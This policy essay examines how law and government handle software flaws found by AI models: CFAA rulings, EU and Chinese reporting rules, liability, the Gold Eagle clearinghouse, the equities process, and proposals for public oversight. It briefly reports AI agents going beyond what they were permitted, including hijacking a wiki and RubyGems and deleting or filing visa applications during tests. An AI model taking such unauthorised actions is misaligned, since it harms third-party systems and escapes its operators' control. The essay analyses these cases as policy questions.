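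An August ruling by the Ninth Circuit appeals court shows how much depends on who is using an AI agent. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops in its users' password-protected Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a lower court blocked the assistant in March because Amazon had not authorised it, regardless of what users allowed. That decision followed a 2016 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit let Facebook revoke a company's access even though Facebook's users had shared their passwords with it.

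On 4 August the appeals court lifted the ban. It found that the user, not Perplexity's tool, accessed Amazon's site, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court ruling on such agents under the CFAA.

The ruling gives developers only limited protection. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a computer. The court also left open whether a developer could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. In Anthropic's own tests, Anthropic or its partner, not a customer, chose the task and ran the model, so it would be hard to call anyone else the user.

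Victims can sue under the CFAA, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000. Deleting 20 visa applications probably costs the victim less than that, but investigating a break-in can easily cost more. Hugging Face has decided not to sue OpenAI. However, OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still unsettled, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

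Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether to use the CFAA, the FTC's rules or a new federal law. A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

### What the EU requires of software makers

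The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They report it through one online platform to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber agency.

| Deadline | What the maker sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
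| 72 hours after learning of it | The affected product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any measures users can take |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report on severity, impact and the fix |

A maker that learns of an attack must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

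Under the act, a flaw is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Attempts don't count. In the PHP embargo, Adermann and Lorenc disagreed over whether attacks had begun. This definition would have supported Adermann, who said that vendors had reported only probing and failed attempts. The reporting duty also excludes nearly all the flaws that AI developers find, because no attacker is known to be using them.

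Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially falls outside the act. A company that sells a router containing a free library has to file reports, but the volunteer who maintains the library doesn't. The act has lighter rules for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in the development, but authorities can't fine them.

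From 11 December 2027, makers will also have to fix flaws without delay, supply security updates and run a coordinated disclosure policy. AI developers count as makers when they sell software that customers install. If attackers used prompt injection to steal keys through a coding agent sold in the EU, its developer would probably have to notify the authorities and affected users instead of quietly changing the documentation.

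Britain and the United States have narrower rules for makers. Since April 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer devices have had to tell British buyers how to report a flaw and how long updates will continue. In the United States, companies seeking approval for a new connected medical device must give the regulator a plan for handling flaws, including coordinated disclosure.

### China's two-day rule

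China requires reports much earlier. Under rules in force since 1 September 2021, a company that provides software or network equipment in China must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. This duty applies even if no one has exploited the flaw and no patch exists.

The same rules bar finders from publishing a flaw before the maker has a patch, unless they agree on early publication with the maker and notify two ministries. Finders also may not publish tools made for attacks or disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Under this wording, a Chinese researcher could report a PHP flaw to the PHP project but not to a foreign coordinator or a list of 100 vendors.

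The rules encourage finders to report to the ministry but don't require it, though the authorities seem to expect it. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

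The two-day rule also affects finders outside China. If Anthropic reports an unpatched flaw to a Chinese manufacturer, the rule requires the manufacturer to tell a Chinese ministry within two days. The same may apply when a Chinese distributor gets early notice of a flaw in shared software, because its own product contains the flaw. Excluding Chinese companies from the embargo would avoid this but leave their customers unprotected on the day the patch is released. The EU's act requires much less early sharing, because manufacturers must report only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

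### Flaws in other companies' products

None of these laws imposes a general duty on an AI developer to report a flaw its model finds in somebody else's software. The EU's act lets finders notify the authorities voluntarily. Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws therefore doesn't break the act's reporting rules.

| | Maker | Finder with no product of its own involved |
|---|---|---|
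| European Union | Must report exploited flaws within 24 hours | May report to the authorities |
| China | Must report every flaw within two days | Encouraged to report, with limits on publishing |
| United States | Duties in some sectors, such as medical devices | No general duty to report |

The exception is software that a company builds into its own products. From December 2027, a company that finds a flaw in such a component will have to report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code for any fix it has written. For example, an AI developer that sells an app containing curl will have to tell the curl project about any flaw it finds in curl. It won't have to report flaws in a library that it scanned but doesn't use in its products. China already requires companies to notify the providers of flawed components.

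This is a sensible place to start, because companies profit from the components they sell. A duty to report every suspected flaw would be harder to defend, because a strict deadline would push Anthropic to send its unreported candidates to maintainers without checking them. A duty that began only once a person had confirmed a serious flaw would avoid most of this problem, though it might also give developers a reason to delay confirming flaws.

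### Who pays when a flaw causes harm?

Suppose a developer's model finds a serious flaw in March and the developer tells nobody. In June an attacker finds the same flaw and uses it to shut down a factory. US law generally doesn't require people to warn strangers about dangers they didn't create, so the factory would probably lose a case against the developer. The factory would also have to prove that a report in March would have prevented the attack, which would be difficult because many reported flaws stay unpatched for months. It would have a better claim if it had hired the developer to examine its software.

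A finder that publishes a flaw before a patch exists runs more legal risk, but the United States gives true information about flaws strong free-speech protection. In August 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three students who planned to explain weaknesses in its fare cards at a hacking conference. A federal judge blocked the talk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Ten days later, after the conference had ended, another judge refused to extend the order because the act probably didn't cover a talk to an audience. That ruling concerned a temporary order, so it didn't settle the law nationwide.

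Publishing a working exploit is riskier than publishing a description of the flaw. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a program while believing that people are likely to use it for computer crime. If a finder breaks an embargo, the other parties may also sue, but only if the finder had agreed to the terms. The forum user who leaked news of the PHP flaws apparently hadn't agreed to any terms.

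Makers that ignore a report have often escaped liability. Software licences usually disclaim it, and US courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is money. Congress also barred suits under the CFAA over negligently designed software. The FTC can sometimes act where private suits fail. In 2013 it accused the phone maker HTC of leaving security holes in millions of devices, partly because HTC had no process for receiving outsiders' reports. HTC settled and agreed to release patches.

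A revised, stricter EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a hacker uses a known flaw to overheat a smart heater and the heater burns down a house, the homeowner can claim from the maker without proving negligence. A missing security update can count as a defect, and the maker can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but only for individuals, so a shop can't use it to claim for lost sales. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its product is still liable.

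A maker held liable may want to recover its costs from a finder that published a flaw early. The directive doesn't make the finder liable, so the maker would have to rely on national law. The outcome would depend on the country and what the finder published. Criminal charges against an AI developer for what others do with its model's findings are even less likely. Just Security explains that prosecutors normally have to prove knowledge or a specific intent to further a crime, and models have many legitimate uses.

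### Do AI safety laws apply?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the term covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. A flaw that Claude finds in a web library is not an incident under this definition, because nothing has happened yet. Break-ins during tests have also caused far less damage than the threshold.

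OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and the public learned of it only when outside researchers found out. The company probably had no legal duty to disclose either case. Governments can use these laws to demand information only about catastrophes, so for anything less they have to use other laws or go to court. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI thinks only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify as catastrophes.

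After Anthropic's October report, the White House task force on AI told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and said this was "not optional". The task force cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but, as Curi and colleagues note, didn't explain how it would enforce the demand or what penalties it would impose. An official statement can't create a crime or a fine without a law behind it. This statement also concerns what the models do, not the flaws they find in other people's software.

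The EU's AI Act comes somewhat closer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, which can include their models' ability to help with hacking. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Shutting down a power grid during a test could meet this definition, but filing 20 false visa applications almost certainly wouldn't. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. It's unclear whether a test counts as "real-world" if the model reaches the internet by mistake.

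## What part do governments play, and who answers to the public?

Few laws govern what AI developers do with the flaws their models find, so governments have mostly relied on cooperation. In early May 2026, the Trump administration met the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and proposed mandatory vetting of models before release, similar to the approval of new medicines, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. A month later, the administration chose a voluntary approach.

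### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury had to consult CISA, the civilian cyber agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may choose to take part. The clearinghouse should stop participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and get the most important patches to users first.

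The order also creates a category of "covered frontier models", AI models whose hacking abilities exceed a certain threshold. The test is classified, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order sets no criteria for choosing them, so the government can help decide who gets a model early without the public being able to see why.

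The order explicitly avoids mandatory licensing and gives nobody a right to sue if the government ignores it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers stay out. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

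Ten days after the order, the government used compulsion anyway. Its ban on access by foreign nationals led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also behind what *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, called "the federal access wall". A developer deciding whether to show the government a model early now has to consider that the government might restrict it.

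The order is firmer about the government's own computers, because CISA can give binding instructions to civilian federal agencies. On 10 June, CISA (2026) told them to patch the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. The shortest deadline is three days. Agencies must sometimes also check whether anyone broke in before the patch was installed.

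The directive also affects some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave providers until 7 December to adopt matching rules. But hospitals, banks and other businesses that don't sell cloud services to the government don't have to follow them.

### What Gold Eagle has done

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. The announcement refers to "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies but doesn't name any. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to take part. The administration had not specified which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect the data.

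Neither the launch announcement nor the detailed accounts published in August and September give the number of flaws handled or patched. There are also no published rules on who may see an unpatched flaw. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was already collecting flaws at its launch, but The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that an official said its administrators were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks.

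Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC runs. A software tool then removes duplicates and helps check the reports. The law firm Wiley writes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that this process supplements CISA's existing disclosure programme, which still takes ordinary reports.

Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) were doubtful about the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris thought CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. She and Chainguard's Dan Lorenc both expected most people to keep reporting directly to maintainers. Lorenc saw more value in telling operators which flaws matter and what to do about them. Unlike individual maintainers, governments know which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting.

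In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She wants the government to measure repair rates and times before and after the clearinghouse's launch, because otherwise nobody will know whether it helped.

The choice of the Treasury is also controversial. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks were among the first users of Mythos, and that fears of an outage in the systems that move money between banks helped draw the Treasury secretary's attention to AI. But Moussouris says researchers and maintainers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, and have no such history with the Treasury. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor would rather restore CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships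 under the Trump administration.

Banks take a particular risk when they report a flaw to the Treasury, because one of the main bank regulators is part of that department. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share certain security information with the government, but Wiley advises participants to check whether the law covers everything they do through Gold Eagle. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and an official said at the launch that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

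### To fix a flaw or to use it

A government that learns of an unpatched flaw can tell the maintainer or use the flaw to break into a foreign ministry's computers. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own hospitals and companies stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that the NSA must disclose flaws in common software unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement" use for them. In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2016) argued that the agency had not complied. Leaked NSA tools had just revealed a flaw in Cisco firewalls that the company no longer sold but many customers still used.

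A public charter from 2017 describes the process. Suppose NSA staff discover a flaw in a common office router that neither the maker nor the public knows about. The NSA has to submit it to a secretariat, also at the NSA. Other agencies then have a few days to say whether the flaw matters to them. A board compares the flaw's value for spying with the danger to American users and companies, considering how widely people use the router and how likely others are to find the flaw. Its members include the CIA, the Treasury and the departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board votes if it can't agree. If it decides to withhold the flaw, it has to reconsider every year.

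The charter has exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with partners and for sensitive operations, and the details are in a classified annex. Congress also requires an annual report to its intelligence committees, with a short public part. The first public figure was for 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. The government doesn't publish how many it keeps. In 2016 the researcher Jason Healey estimated with moderate confidence that the NSA held only dozens, though he had expected hundreds (Fortune, 2016).

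The NSA sometimes discloses valuable flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe one in Windows, according to OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. An earlier case had already shown the danger of waiting too long. The NSA had used another Windows flaw for years before someone stole its attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the patch.

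It is unclear whether the process covers flaws that AI developers report. The order doesn't mention it, and the charter predates both the clearinghouse and the models. The charter exempts flaws from security researchers if the plan is to disclose them quickly. A report that Anthropic sends through Gold Eagle to get a library fixed would probably qualify, so the government should pass it on without debating whether to use the flaw for spying. But if a developer shares a flaw under a confidentiality agreement, the exception for partner agreements could let the government skip the normal review and still know how to exploit the flaw.

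A flaw that NSA staff find themselves with an AI model is easier to classify, because the normal process applies to new discoveries by a government agency. This could become the more common case. The order gives the government early access to the strongest models, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum issued three days later tells agencies to make such models "broadly available to national security professionals". The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days before release, but doesn't specify whether they rule out searching for flaws to exploit.

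The government could remove much of the doubt with a short rule. In 2020, CISA promised not to send the process any flaws that researchers report in federal agencies' own systems under its disclosure directive. The same promise for Gold Eagle would reassure developers and foreign maintainers, but it would also have to bind the NSA.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argues in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the process must change because of the flaws AI finds. Anthropic alone reports about 21 flaws a day, so in two days it reports more than the 39 the government disclosed in all of 2023. A board of senior officials can't discuss that many one at a time.

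Annual reviews are also too slow if others can find the same flaws. If outsiders find a given flaw once a year on average, the chance that it stays unknown to them for a year is e^(−1), or 37%. At one rediscovery every 60 days, the chance is e^(−365/60), or 0.2%. Someone else would then almost certainly have found a withheld flaw before the board reviewed it again. AI therefore weakens the case for keeping flaws, because a flaw that others will soon find is less useful to spies and more dangerous to the public.

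### Europe and Britain

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives reports of flaws | CISA, CERT/CC and Gold Eagle | National response teams and ENISA | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
| Tests or evaluates AI models | CAISI and the NSA | The European Commission | AI Security Institute |
| Decides whether to keep a flaw for spying | A board of several agencies | Each member state | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
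| Outside check on that decision | Intelligence committees in Congress | Depends on the country | A senior judge |

The EU relies more on law. Each member state must name a national response team to help software makers and the people who find flaws deal with each other, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a public database of known flaws. Since September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report flaws that attackers are using. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models and can order evaluations of those models. None of these bodies manages the timetable for handling flaws that an AI developer finds in other people's software.

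EU governments face the same conflict between getting software flaws fixed and using them for spying, but each member state handles its own national security, so the EU has no common process for resolving it. In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the EU's draft rules on reporting flaws. They feared that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, and they wanted the law to forbid using the reports for spying or attacks.

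In Britain, the NCSC helps companies fix flaws, but it is part of GCHQ, which breaks into foreign systems. In 2018, GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds. It starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that decides the hardest cases. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who can see the secret files, reviews how the process works and reports on it. Having the head of the NCSC as chair and a judge as reviewer provides better safeguards than the American process does, but the committee still consists of officials and the public sees no list of withheld flaws.

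The AI Security Institute tests models but can't compel a developer to change one. In April it reported that Mythos had completed a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). That shows the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Public tests like this let governments check a company's account of how dangerous its model is, but not what the company does with the flaws the model finds.

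### What legislators have done

Members of the US Congress have shown more interest in attacks than in disclosure policies. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that members asked four financial regulators at a House hearing on 1 December 2026 whether government databases were safe from AI-powered attacks. A week earlier, an intruder had got into part of the systems of FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. A Federal Reserve regulator said the Fed worked closely with banks to see how they use AI to find and patch flaws, but the hearing was about the agencies' own defences.

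The Congressional Research Service describes one federal bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a draft bill on transparency and security testing. Both concern what a model can do, so a developer could comply with them and still indefinitely withhold the software flaws its models find.

State bills have the same gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten that regulate developers of advanced models and found that none protects people who use AI for security research. A Michigan bill treats a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk that developers must plan for, so a developer might block legitimate researchers along with attackers. Britain plans a legal defence for researchers, but *Policy Pulse* estimated that it would protect only 300 out of 69,600.

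### The democratic objection

The case for public control of disclosure has five steps.

1. A flaw in shared software can harm people who have never dealt with the company that found it. A hospital's patients depend on libraries that neither they nor the hospital chose.
2. The finder decides whom to tell first, and everyone else stays exposed for longer. It also decides when to publish, which can put people at risk if there is no patch.
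3. The people exposed usually can't see these decisions, appeal against them or replace the people who make them.
4. The company can change its rules alone. In November 2026, Anthropic cut its deadline for serious flaws by two thirds, and maintainers had no vote.
5. Anyone with this much power over strangers should have to answer to them.

AI companies' discoveries can affect far more than one program. In early December, US officials said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" on cryptography, according to a headline from The Record in *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*. Cryptography protects nearly every bank transfer and private message, so most people have a stake in what those companies found and whom they told.

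Someone might reject the fifth step by comparing the finder to a neighbour who notices broken locks on several houses in the street. The neighbour does a favour by warning anyone and owes nobody an explanation for starting with friends. This comparison works better for a volunteer researcher than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because AI developers also build and sell tools that make software flaws easier to find, which increases the danger for people they don't warn. A company that publishes an unpatched flaw also makes matters worse for some people, whereas a neighbour who says nothing leaves the street as it was.

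### Three replies

Defenders of the current system can point out that disclosure has been largely private for decades. Private researchers published flaws on the Bugtraq mailing list, and Google set the 90-day standard without legislation. Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and the government didn't need to step in. The record partly supports him, since vendors fixed nearly all the flaws Project Zero reported before they were published. But Project Zero handled 2,131 flaws under its deadline in about eleven years, while Anthropic sent maintainers more than twice as many findings in roughly its first nine months, although many had no human review. Rules that were tolerable for one small team may not be for companies that affect thousands of projects at once.

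The need for speed and secrecy is a better reason to keep legislators out of individual cases. When news of the PHP flaws leaked, the team had hours to choose a new release date. A public hearing would have been absurd, and even a private vote among officials might have taken too long. General rules don't need the same speed or secrecy. Anthropic announced its new deadlines about six weeks before they take effect, and an attacker would have gained nothing from a public discussion of whether 30 days was too short.

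State control also has dangers. Governments want to use flaws for spying, and China's rule gives a ministry early knowledge of every flaw a company finds in its own product. A government can favour its own companies or cut off foreigners, as the United States did in June. It can also lose the information it collects. Bracken reports recent breaches at the CIA, FBI and FinCEN, and Moussouris recalls that CISA left the keys to some of its cloud accounts in public view for six months.

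Keeping unpatched flaws in a central store makes a theft more damaging. The average number in the store equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays. If the store received 21 a day, Anthropic's recent pace, and kept each for 60 days, a thief would find about 1,260 unpatched flaws. If each stayed for ten days, the thief would find about 210. Gold Eagle's shortage of analysts causes delays, which increase the number of flaws a thief could steal.

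A national government also answers only to its own voters. Websites around the world run on PHP, and a clinic in Kenya whose site uses it has no more influence over the US Treasury than over Anthropic. Giving the decisions to the US government would make them more democratic almost only for Americans.

### Testing the remedies

The replies are stronger as objections to public control of individual flaws than to public control of the rules. The table applies this distinction to five remedies.

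| Remedy | What it could fix | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting required by law | Hidden backlogs and missed deadlines | Reports with technical details create a target for spies and thieves |
| Independent audit | Figures that only the company can check | An auditor that depends on the company |
| Oversight by legislators | Rules that companies or agencies change alone | Slow, partisan and national |
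| International coordinator | Favouritism towards one country | More parties who could leak or misuse a flaw |
| Seats for maintainers and the public | Decisions made without those affected | Members with no real power or no time |

A reporting law could help a lot without collecting any technical details. It could require large finders to publish, every three months, how many unfixed flaws they hold, how old and serious the flaws are, and how many have passed their deadline. The law should also cover findings that nobody has checked yet, since a company could otherwise keep its reported backlog small by delaying checks. Anthropic already publishes some of these totals, so the cost would be modest. A threshold of, say, 100 reports a year would exempt individual researchers. The law could also require companies to publish how they choose who receives a fix early and how long others wait for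 it.

These figures would be more credible if someone outside the company checked them. In Britain's review of GCHQ, a judge examines secret decisions and reports publicly without revealing the secrets. An auditor of AI developers could work the same way if a public body appointed it, a levy on the companies funded it, and it reported to the legislature. It wouldn't need to approve anything in advance, so it wouldn't delay repairs.

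Only legislators can create these duties or limit what intelligence agencies do with a flaw, though they are poorly placed to judge disclosure dates. They could require Gold Eagle to publish its members, rules and results, and bar agencies from using its reports for spying. They could also address the causes of slow repair. Moussouris proposes making commercial vendors liable for flawed software, funding open-source maintainers, and requiring vendors to spend a share of their profits on the libraries they use. These measures would probably protect more people than supervising the finders would, because far more flaws are waiting to be fixed than are waiting for a decision about publication.

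An international coordinator would answer the objection that one country decides for everyone. An article that Schneier (2026) summarises in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* calls for a coordinated national and international effort that includes vendors and operators. In July, CISA and the NSA worked with British, Dutch and Japanese agencies to publish CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), but that is a guide to good practice among friendly countries. A body that included the United States, China and Russia and told each of them about unpatched flaws would be worse than having none, because every member would have a reason to exploit the flaws before the others patched them.

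Even without holding such secrets, the coordinator could set common deadlines, keep a list of trusted contacts in each country, and help settle disputes over who should get early notice. It would need money from several governments. The CVE programme depends on one government, and in April 2025 its funding nearly ran out.

Maintainers and users should have separate seats on any body that advises on the rules, because maintainers usually want more time before a flaw is published, while users may want to hear about it sooner so they can switch off a feature. Someone would also have to pay the maintainers who serve, since unpaid committee work would take time that someone as busy as curl's Daniel Stenberg needs for fixing flaws.

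Such seats could easily have little effect if the company were free to ignore the advice. A modest safeguard would require a developer to publish proposed changes to its rules, accept comments for 30 days and explain its final decision, except in emergencies. Anthropic could have done this with its new deadlines if it had started a few weeks earlier. Maintainers could then have told the company whether they can patch a serious flaw within 30 days.
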